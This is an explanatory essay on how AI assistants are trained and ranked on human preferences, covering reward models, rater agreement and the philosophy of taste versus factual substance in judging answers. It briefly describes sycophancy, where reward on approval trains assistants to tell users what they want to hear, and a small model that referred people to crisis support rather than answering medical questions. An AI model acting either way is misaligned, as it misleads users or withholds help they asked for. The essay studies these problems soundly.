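# Which parts of an AI assistant's helpfulness are matters of user taste

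## How assistants are trained and ranked on human approval

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that its developers have trained to answer questions and carry out requests. Developers want the answers to be helpful, and for many aspects of helpfulness their best test is to show people two answers and record which one they prefer. They use these records to train the assistant and to rank it against other assistants.

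People's preferences between answers depend partly on tone, length and layout, which are matters of taste, and partly on accuracy and sound advice, where a reader can prefer the worse answer without noticing. The usual methods of collecting preferences combine all of this into a single click.

### From a click to a trained assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text, and at that stage it makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only this first stage of training, named George W. Bush and then ran on through the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which also had the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped.

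In those later stages, developers first train the model to imitate good example answers, then tune it on human preferences, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert describes RLHF as working largely on style and on preferences that are hard to quantify. Developers also reward the model for right answers on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and these tasks take up a growing share of the computing. But developers still need somebody's judgement for qualities no program can check, such as whether a letter of condolence is warm enough.

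Lambert presents two answers to the prompt "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day, and a quiet, dark bedroom. The other is a plan with headings, three numbered steps for tonight, a list of daily habits, and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. A rater, someone a developer pays or invites to judge answers, reads both and clicks on one. The rater usually did not write the prompt, whereas the user wants to sleep better and will act on the answer.

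Many rating forms ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer. A common version has five points, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. An early form from the AI company Anthropic had eight points, with no option for a tie. Developers commonly discard the strength before training and keep only which answer the rater preferred. The result is a preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt, usually labeled "chosen" and "rejected". "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that answer to the other one. Both answers may be wrong, as Lambert points out, and the pair can still go into training.

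The next step is to build a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book. Developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single score. They then train the model on a large set of preference pairs until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones.

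In the next stage, the assistant generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because without it training tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Raters take no part in this stage, so the reward model stands in for them, including on prompts that none of them saw.

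### The Bradley-Terry formula

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from pairwise comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden score, r, and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

When answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that people prefer A is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score does not change it. A reward of 4 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

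Suppose 100 raters compare the two answers about sleep, and 70 choose the single sentence while 30 choose the plan. Training adjusts the scores to make these choices as probable as possible. If p is the predicted probability that the sentence wins, this means minimising −70 log p − 30 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7. The formula then gives exp(rA − rB) = 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.33, so the gap between the scores is ln 2.33 ≈ 0.85.

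At least two different crowds could have produced this number. In one, 60 of the 100 raters are in a hurry and click at random, splitting 30 to 30, while the 40 who read carefully all prefer the sentence, so the total is 70 to 30. In the other, everybody reads carefully, and 70 people like short answers while 30 like plans. The gap is 0.85 in both cases. For the first crowd that is too small, since the sentence is the better answer for everyone. For the second it has the wrong sign for 30 people, and hiring more raters will not help, because a larger sample only makes the estimate of 70 per cent more precise. Distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for an answer instead of a single number, are one attempt to keep some of the information lost in the 0.85.

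The formula also assumes that all answers to a prompt sit on one scale of quality, the same scale for every rater. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what training recovers when that is false. They proved that it yields the set of single scores whose predictions come closest to the recorded preferences, with more weight on the pairs that raters compared more often. Closest can still be far off. Add a third answer about sleep, a friendly paragraph, and take an invented crowd of 100:

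- 40 people rank the sentence first, then the plan, then the paragraph
- 30 rank the plan first, then the paragraph, then the sentence
- 30 rank the paragraph first, then the sentence, then the plan

Nobody here is careless or inconsistent. The sentence beats the plan 70 to 30, and the plan beats the paragraph 70 to 30. On a single scale the two gaps of 0.85 would have to add up, so that the sentence beat the paragraph by about 84 to 16. In fact 60 of the 100 prefer the paragraph. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best scores that the formula can find give these predictions:

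| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Prediction of the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence against plan | 70% | 53% |
| Plan against paragraph | 70% | 53% |
| Sentence against paragraph | 40% | 57% |

The fitted scores are nearly flat, they describe none of the three groups, and they pick the wrong winner in the last comparison.

### One verdict for the whole answer

A rater's overall preference can combine several criteria. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of preference pairs that the chip company Nvidia released in 2024. Three to five raters judged each pair and gave an overall preference, from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction. The guidelines listed four criteria in order of priority: following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity.

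The guidelines rank correctness above layout, but a rater's mark doesn't show which one decided the comparison. "Much better" applies when only one answer is correct, and also when the two differ greatly in readability and formatting. In one worked example, the prompt asks for a list of ways to raise oxygen emissions, with lower-case letters as item markers. The losing answer used capital letters and also made false statements about respiration, and the rater's single mark covered both faults. "Slightly better" is more informative, because raters were to use it only when the answers did not differ in correctness or in following instructions. The guidelines allow that such a difference may be "a matter of personal preference".

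The same raters also scored every answer separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness scores alone and another on all five. The first reached 93.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, and the second reached 92.4. The margin is small, but using a single score is also more practical because nobody has to decide how much weight to give correctness relative to brevity.

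### Voting leaderboards and LLM judges

Public rankings of assistants use the same kind of record. The best-known voting leaderboard is Arena, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced as *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one, or for "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over marks out of ten because they could not expect a large and changing public to score answers consistently. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the votes into a ranking by scoring each model rather than each answer. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes.

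Arena's voters write their own prompts, so they resemble users more closely than most paid raters do. They still cast one vote on the whole answer. A model can gain votes by giving long or heavily formatted answers, and an adjustment called style control estimates how much of its score came from that.

An LLM judge is a language model that does the rater's job, comparing two answers to a prompt according to written instructions. Human preference data can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so many developers use LLM judges to produce training pairs as well as to test finished models. Lambert reprints an influential set of instructions from MT-Bench, an early test of chat models. The instructions tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, not to let length affect the result, and to choose A, B or a tie. They don't explain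 how to reward detail while ignoring length.

### Measuring how far raters agree

Researchers who collect such verdicts want to know how often raters agree, and the plain percentage can mislead, since two people who toss coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs of answers, each picks the first answer half the time, and they agree on 80 pairs. They would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

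Kappa falls when nearly all the ratings are alike. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit to breed. One said yes 58 times and the other 53 times, and they agreed on 53 dogs, or 88 per cent. Two people who say yes that often would agree about 86 per cent of the time by chance, which leaves little room to do better, and kappa was only 0.18. Kowalska and colleagues then kept the seven disagreements but rearranged the data so that each examiner said yes about half the time. Chance agreement dropped to 50 per cent and kappa rose to 0.77.

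If 95 of an assistant's 100 answers are factually right, raters who mark answers as right or wrong will give nearly all of them the same mark, and kappa for correctness can be low even though the raters hardly ever differ. Raters may split more evenly over which of two tones is nicer. A lower kappa for correctness than for tone would therefore be weak evidence that people disagree more about facts.

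A high kappa also doesn't always mean that raters saw things the same way. Wang and colleagues used a weighted version, which penalises opposite "much better" verdicts far more than opposite slight preferences. On the raw verdicts it was 0.489. They then kept only the three most similar verdicts on each pair and dropped the 10 per cent of pairs on which even those three lay far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Finally, they dropped the pairs whose average rounded to no preference, 22 per cent of the samples, and kappa reached 0.878. This last step removed pairs on which two raters slightly preferred one answer and the third slightly preferred the other. Kappa rose because disagreements were removed from the dataset. Removing them is sensible if the dissenting rater was careless, but it deletes a real preference if that rater just liked a different layout.

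Kappa also compares raters only with each other, not with the facts, so raters who share a mistake will score well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Lambert contrasts two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where it is hard to say what a wrong choice would be, with a question about who is president, where it is easy. Most prompts fall somewhere between, and one preference can involve both kinds of judgment. Liu and colleagues reproduce a pair of answers to a question about who the president of South Africa was. One gave only the name Jacob Zuma, who had already left office. The preferred answer named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. A rater who picked Zuma would have been wrong about the president, but a rater who merely found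 the reminder tiresome would not have been wrong about anything, and the pair records both reactions as a single preference.

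## When approval makes an answer good and when it only suggests that it is

Ruth asks an assistant to explain in three sentences why bread goes stale. It does, and she likes the answer at that length. Colin asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. He is pleased with the clear, friendly answer, but it gives the limit as eight grams. The limit on the packet is four grams, and eight can damage the liver.

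Ruth and Colin would both click the thumbs-up button. Ruth's approval makes three sentences the right length for her, and no fact about bread or prose could show that the length is wrong while she is content with it. Colin's approval is at most a sign that his answer is good, and here it is misleading because eight grams is unsafe.

Approval is constitutive when it makes part of an answer good, so the user cannot be wrong about that part. It is evidential when it is only a sign, possibly mistaken, that the part is good. The distinction applies to each component of an answer that a reader could judge separately. Length is a taste component, because the user's approval settles whether it is good. The dose is a substance component, because pharmacology settles whether it is right. Colin's single click covers both the dose and the friendly tone, but he is an authority only on the tone. Other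 components, such as how confident an answer sounds, combine taste and substance. Developers who reward all approval alike risk training assistants into sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### Four tests

Four questions help to decide which kind of approval is at work.

| Question | Ruth's three sentences | Colin's eight grams |
|---|---|---|
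| Could the user turn out to be wrong? | No. She might miscount the sentences, but she can't be wrong that she likes the length. | Yes. He is wrong already and doesn't know it. |
| Would the user defer to someone who knows more? | No. A baker knows more about bread, but not about how much Ruth wants to read. | Yes. He would drop the figure once a pharmacist corrected it. |
| Would new facts settle a dispute? | No. If a friend thinks three sentences too few, no study of bread will show who is right. | Yes. The packet settles it. |
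| Can two people disagree with neither at fault? | It seems so. Ruth likes three sentences and her friend likes ten. | No. If Colin says eight grams and his sister says four, at least one of them is wrong. |

The questions only work when asked about one component of an answer at a time. Ruth knows whether she likes three-sentence answers, but she may be wrong that three sentences can cover everything she needs. If she wants to keep bread fresh and the answer leaves out freezing, it is incomplete, even if she likes how short it is.

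Deference is an imperfect sign, because people also defer out of politeness or lack of confidence. Suppose a friend who writes for a living persuades Ruth to try longer answers, and she comes to like them. The friend has introduced her to something new. Colin, by contrast, should accept the pharmacist's lower figure whether or not he ever comes to like it.

New facts can also change a preference without showing that it was wrong. Ruth may want ten sentences once she learns that she has to explain staling to a class, but the right length still depends on her approval. The correct dose, by contrast, is the one on the packet, even if Colin never reads it.

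The last question is harder than it looks, because some philosophers deny that two people can ever disagree without one of them being mistaken.

### The argument that somebody must be wrong

If Ruth says "I want three sentences" and Colin says "I want ten", they don't contradict each other. But suppose they both read the two answers about sleep from Lambert's book, the single sentence and the long plan. If Ruth says the sentence is the better answer and Colin says it isn't, he contradicts her, as raters contradict each other when they mark opposite answers as better.

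In *Faultless Disagreement*, the philosopher Max Kölbel defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes something the other believes to be false, and neither has made a mistake. In his main example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better painter than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them, and it seems that either would be making a mistake if she changed her mind. Kölbel doesn't hold that every disagreement about taste is faultless. A man who has forgotten what an actress looked like may wrongly judge her less pretty than Grace Kelly, and seeing a photograph would correct his mistake.

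The argument against faultless disagreement needs only two premises.

- The truth premise: it is true that p if and only if p. (It is true that snow is white if and only if snow is white.)
- The mistake premise: it is a mistake to believe something that is not true.

Let p be the claim that the sentence is better than the plan, which Ruth believes and Colin denies. Suppose that p. Then, by the truth premise, Colin's belief is not true, and by the mistake premise he has made a mistake. Suppose instead that p is false. Then Ruth's belief is not true, and she has made a mistake. Either way, one of them is at fault. The argument doesn't depend on whether the subject is sleep, prose or painting, so if it works, it rules out faultless disagreement about anything.

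Realists accept this conclusion and hold that either Ruth or Colin is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. Kölbel objects that a plain realist cannot explain why two people who disagree about how many others are in a room will count again, while two people who disagree about whether sardines are tasty feel no need to investigate. A milder realist says that both parties may have reasoned perfectly and one still has a false belief. Kölbel finds it odd that a flawless method, applied to all the evidence, should lead anyone to a falsehood. He also considers a version by the philosopher Crispin Wright, which uses a stricter logic to block the step to "one of them is wrong". Even in that logic, a rearranged proof still shows that it is not the case that neither is wrong.

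The milder realism depends on a distinction between two senses of "fault", which Palmira draws in *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*. A belief can be faultless because the person formed it properly, or because it is true. A careful rater who relied on an outdated medical textbook might approve Colin's dose, and the dose would be just as dangerous. In *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, Baker (2014) uses this point against realists who explain faultlessness as good reasoning on both sides. One person can have good reason to believe that a pint of milk costs 50p, and another can have good reason to believe that it costs 60p. If good reasoning were enough, their dispute would be as faultless as one about Mozart and Beethoven.

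Contextualists say that "better" contains a hidden "by my standards". Ruth means that the sentence is better by her standards, Colin means that it is not better by his, and both are right. This explains how neither is mistaken, but it seems to remove the disagreement too, since the two claims are compatible. Palmira discusses a fix proposed by Dan López de Sa, in which each speaker assumes that the other shares their standards, so the speakers conflict even though their statements are compatible. Critics reply that people can disagree without assuming this, and without ever talking to each other. Two raters who judge the same pair of answers on different days can disagree in this way.

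Expressivists say that Ruth has voiced a liking rather than stated anything true or false, so the truth premise doesn't apply. Kölbel presents them with a dilemma. If likings can't contradict each other, as A. J. Ayer held, then Ruth and Colin don't disagree. If they can, as Simon Blackburn allows, then an opponent can restate the mistake premise without the word "true" (if not-p, it is a mistake to judge that p), and the proof still works.

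Kölbel's own answer is relativism. Ruth and Colin dispute the same claim, but its truth can vary with a person's perspective. He revises the mistake premise to say that it is a mistake to believe what is not true in one's own perspective. Ruth and Colin each believe what is true in their own perspective, so neither is at fault. Kölbel holds that on objective matters, the rules that determine which perspective a person has can rule out such differences, so no perspective makes eight grams safe.

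Palmira points out that Ruth assesses Colin's belief from her own perspective, in which it is false, so to her he does seem to be at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* entry includes another objection. If the point of asserting something is to pass on a belief, it is unclear what Ruth passes on to Colin when she tells him something that is true for her and false for him.

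For anyone collecting preferences, the most important difference is between realism and the other three views. If there is a fact about which tone is better, raters in the minority are probably mistaken, and a majority vote is a reasonable estimate of that fact. Otherwise, neither side need be mistaken, and combining their votes discards a real difference between them. Contextualists, expressivists and relativists disagree about the meaning of "better", but a dataset that records who gave each verdict would suit all of them. Even the milder realist would struggle to justify overruling Ruth, because they could not show that she is wrong rather than Colin.

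### Hume's case for better judges

So far, everyone has seemed equally competent to judge matters of taste. David Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste* begins from a similar view and then argues against it. It describes a school of thought on which "All sentiment is right", because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. On this view, if a thousand people hold different opinions about a matter of fact, only one opinion is true, but their different feelings about the same object can all be right.

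Hume replied that nobody consistently treats all tastes as equal. A critic who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would look as foolish as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife's mountain. People treat tastes as equal only when the works are nearly equal.

Hume explained the difference with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both find it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron, and the company laughs at them. When the barrel is empty, they find an old key on a leather thong inside. The pleasure of wine is in the drinker, but it depends on qualities in the wine, and some drinkers detect more of these than others. Hume's good judge of art has good sense and a delicate perception, has practice in judging the art in question, has compared many works and is free of prejudice. Where such judges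 agree, their joint verdict is the standard of taste.

Hume's argument is a serious challenge to treating literary style as pure taste. Suppose Ruth asks for a short poem and is delighted with one whose metre is clumsy and whose images she would recognise as stock if she had read more poetry. Hume would say that she has missed a real flaw, like a drinker who fails to notice the taste of leather in a wine. She might even agree, and ask a friend who reads poetry to look it over. That kind of deference normally marks a substance component.

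Hume also predicted that experience changes people's verdicts, and there is evidence of this in votes on AI assistants. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on the site Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only votes on models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1 per cent. The share rose among returning voters, whom the researchers could identify only by network address, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The ranking of the models changed much less. Among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

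Practice and comparison evidently change people's judgements, but this doesn't show that the judgements improve. Chen and colleagues allow that voters may notice more faults in the same answer, as a practised taster would, or may simply demand more before they accept one. Only the first change would support Hume, and we can't tell the two apart from the votes. People also vote on whole answers, so some of their increased strictness may be about accuracy rather than taste.

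Baker brings Hume into the modern debate by asking when disagreement stops being faultless. Two people who disagree about whether Mozart or Beethoven was the better composer may both be blameless. Somebody who ranks "Three Blind Mice" above Beethoven's Fifth Symphony doesn't seem blameless in the same way. A simple relativist has to treat the two cases alike, since the nursery rhyme may really be better by that listener's standards. The relativist could reply that a person's standards are their refined preferences, not their present ones. But if refining a preference makes it better in some absolute sense, there is an objective standard. If refining only means listening for longer, the listener may still prefer the nursery rhyme.

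Baker's alternative takes its main idea from Hume. A claim about beauty is true if ideal critics who have judged the matter all accept it, false if they all accept its denial, and neither true nor false if they disagree. The claim that Mozart's music is more beautiful than Beethoven's would be neither true nor false, while the nursery rhyme would rank lower. Baker offers this as a workable theory without claiming to have proved it.

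Hume thought some differences of taste were blameless because they come from temperament or from a person's age and country. He included the preference for concise over copious writing among them. In his view, no standard decides between such preferences, and a critic who approves of only one style is making an error. So his argument doesn't count against Ruth's three sentences, because it applies to how well somebody has carried out a style, not to which style a reader ought to prefer.

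Whether approval makes an answer good also depends on what the writing is for. Hume held that a work should be judged by how well it serves its purpose, which for oratory is persuasion. If Ruth wants the poem for a friend's wedding, its purpose is to please the guests. She may be wrong about whether it will, so her approval of its style is only evidence that it will. If she wants a poem to read by herself, its purpose is to please her. A critic could truthfully tell her that better poems exist and that she might learn to enjoy them more, but it would not follow that this poem had failed her. Some people may be better judges of literary merit than others, but a poem's helpfulness to one reader still depends on that reader.

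### Why a rater cannot stand in for the user

Ruth's approval settles whether her answer is the right length because she is the person who wanted it. A rater who reads the same answer is an authority on their own likings, but the answer was written for Ruth, and a developer collects the rater's verdict to learn what will suit users like her. As information about Ruth, the verdict fails all four tests for constitutive approval. The rater could be wrong about her, and ought to defer to her because she knows more. A new fact, her own reaction, would settle any dispute. And if the rater believes that she would enjoy a chatty tone and she wouldn't, the rater is at fault. A rater's liking is therefore evidential even for tone and length, where the user's own liking is constitutive.

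A rater's approval is better evidence of what a user will like when more people share the same taste. In the crowd of 100 careful readers, 70 prefer the single sentence about sleep and 30 prefer the plan. A rater and a user picked at random from that crowd would agree about 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), not much better than a coin toss. A developer who polled the whole crowd and gave everyone the majority's choice would suit 70 per cent, while asking each user could suit everybody. If 95 of the 100 shared the preference, a random rater and user would agree about 90 per cent of the time, and asking would gain much less.

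Raters can also try to set their own tastes aside. Hume expected critics to do this when judging a speech, by imagining themselves in the audience it addressed. People usually make judgements of taste from their own point of view, but the linguist Peter Lasersohn noticed that in ordinary speech they sometimes take someone else's (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A parent who asks a child on a roller coaster "Is this fun?" means fun for the child.

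*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) tested how well outsiders can predict a user's ratings of a conversation. Crowd workers chatted with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, either about an emotional experience of their own or about a topic such as the piano. They then rated on five-point scales how much they liked the conversation and how closely the system's style matched theirs. For 96 of these conversations, three outsiders read the transcript and answered the same questions as if they were the user.

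The outsiders' average liking correlated with the user's at only 0.14 in the emotional conversations and 0.35 in the factual ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Their ratings of stylistic similarity correlated with the user's at −0.28 and 0.01, neither distinguishable from zero. Yet style mattered to the users, whose own ratings of stylistic similarity correlated with their liking at 0.75 and 0.67. In one conversation about a tax return, the system kept saying things like "cutting it close, huh?" The outsiders rated the similarity of style 4.33 out of 5, while the user rated it 2. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user had started out more formal and had to adapt, and that the outsiders noticed only that the two ended up sounding alike.

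Part of this gap is probably noise. The outsiders barely agreed with one another, and an average of three unreliable ratings can't closely match anything. The sample was also small and covered only casual chat, so outsiders may do better with short practical answers. Still, the gap appeared even though the outsiders had the full transcript and were explicitly told to take the user's side.

Outsiders have similar trouble with emotions. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then asked other people and language models to identify what the author had expressed. On a scale where 1 is an exact match with the author's labels, readers of the author's own age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and readers who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. Language models scored 0.40,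 still far from an exact match. Naming an emotion in a post is a different task from predicting whether somebody will like an answer, but an LLM judge that predicts a user's reaction is also an outsider.

Matching raters to users more closely is an obvious but expensive remedy. In the pilot for *EMPA* (2026), which evaluates how well assistants empathise with people of different personalities, annotators tried to judge replies as an assigned character would. They struggled with characters unlike themselves, such as elite climbers or people with rare diseases, and fell back on stereotypes. The same reply could comfort one person and patronise another, and the researchers concluded that true labels would need raters who really resembled each character. Some raters may not even have stable preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines this possibility by checking how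 consistently each person rates prompts on the same theme.

### When the user regrets a preference

Suppose Ruth is content with her three sentences, but a week later says she should have asked for more. If her approval made the length right, her regret is puzzling. It could have several explanations.

A user who asks for three sentences is predicting what she will like before she has read any answer, and she may be wrong. The length is right if she approves of it once she has read the answer, and her instruction is strong evidence that she will. An assistant still has good reason to follow the instruction, since nobody else is better placed to make the prediction.

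Her recorded choice may also have been unreliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of what people want assistants to do with remembered information, had ten people judge the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Choices first marked "much better" held up in 74 per cent of cases, and those marked "slightly better" in 59 per cent. A single choice is therefore imperfect evidence of a user's taste, even when the user makes it.

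Ruth's taste may have changed. Kölbel imagines believing on Monday that Matisse is better than Picasso, looking at more paintings on Tuesday, and dropping the belief on Wednesday. He would call Monday's belief false, though it would still be true that he preferred Matisse on Monday. Ruth can likewise decide that longer answers are better without having been wrong about what she liked before. The three sentences suited her when she read them, but the assistant should write more next time.

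Or she may regret the answer's content rather than its length. If her bread went stale because the answer left out freezing, she did like having three sentences, but she was wrong to think they told her what she needed. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for second thoughts of this kind in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. For two weeks, a browser extension asked eight people to rate their conversations with an assistant, then asked again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation arriving by email. In the 71 conversations they rated twice, trust fell more often than it rose, and people said it fell because they had checked the answer or seen how things turned out. The result is tentative because there were only eight participants. But trust in an answer depends largely on whether the answer is right, so these people were correcting evidential approval, as Colin would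 after talking to the pharmacist.

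## Tone, length, format, correctness: sorting the components

Ruth's three sentences and Colin's eight grams are easy to sort. Other components are harder because the user's approval settles only part of them. The table gives the results of the four tests for thirteen components. "Partly" means that a test gives different results for different parts of a component. The sorting doesn't depend on how often raters agree, since they can disagree about a fact and nearly all prefer the same tone.

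| Component | Can the user be wrong? | Would the user defer? | Would facts settle a dispute? | Can two people differ without fault? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting and warmth | No | No | No | Yes | Taste |
| Formality | No | No | No | Yes | Taste |
| Humour | No | No | No | Yes | Taste |
| Emoji | No | No | No | Yes | Taste |
| Literary style | Partly | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes | Taste, though Hume would object about workmanship |
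| Length | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mixed: taste until a cut removes something the user needs |
| Layout | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mixed: taste until the answer becomes harder to follow |
| Technical level | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mixed: depends on what the user already knows |
| Expressed confidence | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mixed: the phrasing is taste, the degree of certainty is a claim |
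| Completeness | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Substance |
| Correctness | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Substance |
| Safety warnings | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Substance |
| Following instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Substance |

The rows classed as taste apply when the user is also the reader. If Colin asks the assistant to write a job application, its formality has to suit an employer, and he can be wrong about what employers expect.

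A user's taste can also change with the occasion. The same person can reasonably want sympathy about a divorce but not about a software bug. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of whether assistants remember how people like to be treated, reviews earlier studies of formality, empathy and the amount of guidance. In most of these studies, the best setting depended on the task, the circumstances or the user's existing knowledge. In one study, people who could adjust a chatbot's empathy set it highest for questions about wellbeing and lowest for coding, and some found the empathy padded or fake.

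How warm a reply is and whether the user wants warmth are separate questions. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, found that people gave the same text very different empathy scores but tended to agree on which replies to a question were more empathetic. A developer can't infer from that agreement whether a particular user would like the more empathetic reply.

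Following instructions is the least obvious of the substance components. Ruth decides what she meant by "three sentences", but she can miscount, and the number of sentences doesn't depend on whether she likes the response. An assistant can be wrong to omit a safety warning or wrong to include one. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, the accuracy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 43 to 29 per cent. The model sometimes referred people to crisis support instead of answering.

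### Length and what a cut removes

Suppose one answer to Colin's question gives the four-gram limit and adds that many cold and flu remedies also contain paracetamol, so people who take both can exceed the limit without noticing. A second answer gives only the limit, and Colin prefers it because it is shorter. If he has a cold, he has made the worse choice, but he can't tell because the shorter answer leaves out the warning that would have changed his mind.

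To study length by itself, researchers therefore have to decide first what the answer must contain. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) uses prompts for which a short answer is enough, and measures how much text assistants add beyond a minimal sufficient answer. Any length above that minimum is a matter of Colin's taste, while a dispute over a shorter answer is about completeness. The minimum depends on what the user wants the answer for.

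Assistants often write far more than the minimum. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compares models' answers to legal research questions with those of experts, which average 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words, and only one model wrote less than the experts. Models that wrote more tended to be more accurate, but GPT-5.5 had the second-best accuracy with only about 990 words, so the longer answers were probably more accurate because abler models wrote them, not because of their length. Much of the extra text was headings, background, and explanations of undisputed points. A lawyer could reasonably like or dislike this material, as long as the legal conclusion is there and easy to find.

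Longer replies can also hinder understanding. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined what students wrote after an AI tutor replied to them. Each additional 100 words in the tutor's reply was associated with about 20 per cent lower odds that the student showed understanding and about 10 per cent higher odds of renewed confusion. The study did not deliberately vary length, so the tutor may have written more to students who were already struggling. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding even after the analysis controlled for length, which suggests that the content of the extra words matters more than their number.

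### Layout and technical level

Whether a user prefers paragraphs or bullet points is a matter of taste, but layout also affects whether people can use an answer. Someone who has to take four medicines at different times may prefer a paragraph and still take the wrong tablet, which a timetable might have prevented. If an assistant draws a table out of dashes and vertical bars, a blind user's screen reader may read the punctuation aloud, so the user loses track of which number belongs to which column. Other people can check for these failures regardless of which layout the user prefers.

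People partly share a standard of readability. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that cooperative speakers are truthful, give enough information but not too much, stay relevant, and are clear. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge to apply versions of these maxims to answers to questions from Reddit. Two people then checked a sample of its verdicts. One accepted 71 per cent of the verdicts on clarity and 51 per cent of those on relevance, and the other accepted 84 and 73 per cent. An LLM judge can therefore apply a norm of clear writing with moderate success, but much less reliably than one can check a dose against the packet. Pawar and colleagues note that the maxims don't extend directly to humour or sarcasm, which fits treating humour as a matter of taste.

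The right technical level depends on what the user knows, which is a fact about the user. Psychologists describe an expertise reversal effect, in which detailed guidance helps beginners but hinders people who already know the material. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a study of real conversations, found a related pattern in finance, where an answer's readability was more strongly linked to clarification when the user's own prompt was hard to read. This evidence is preliminary, because a complicated prompt may reflect financial jargon rather than the person's ability, but it suggests that nobody can judge an answer's technical level without considering who is reading.

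Ruth knows better than anyone else what she understands, but she can misjudge it. She may think an explanation is clear, then find she can't repeat it to her class. Simplifying can also make an answer false. "Bread goes stale because it dries out" is easy to follow, but bread goes stale even in a sealed bag, mainly because its starch recrystallises. Ruth's preference for easy explanations is a matter of taste, but it doesn't make the drying explanation true.

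### Confidence and bad news

The confidence an assistant expresses is a claim that can be false even when the rest of the answer is correct. "The limit is definitely four grams" and "I think the limit is four grams, but check the packet" give the same dose but differ in how far they suggest the user should rely on it. If an assistant writes "definitely" in 100 answers and 70 of them are right, it overstates its reliability, even in the 70 correct answers. Hedging can be equally misleading. An assistant that writes "some people believe the earth is round" understates the evidence.

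How the assistant words its uncertainty is still partly a matter of taste. Colin may prefer "nine times out of ten" to "very likely", or want the doubt stated once at the end instead of throughout, as long as the answer conveys the same degree of uncertainty.

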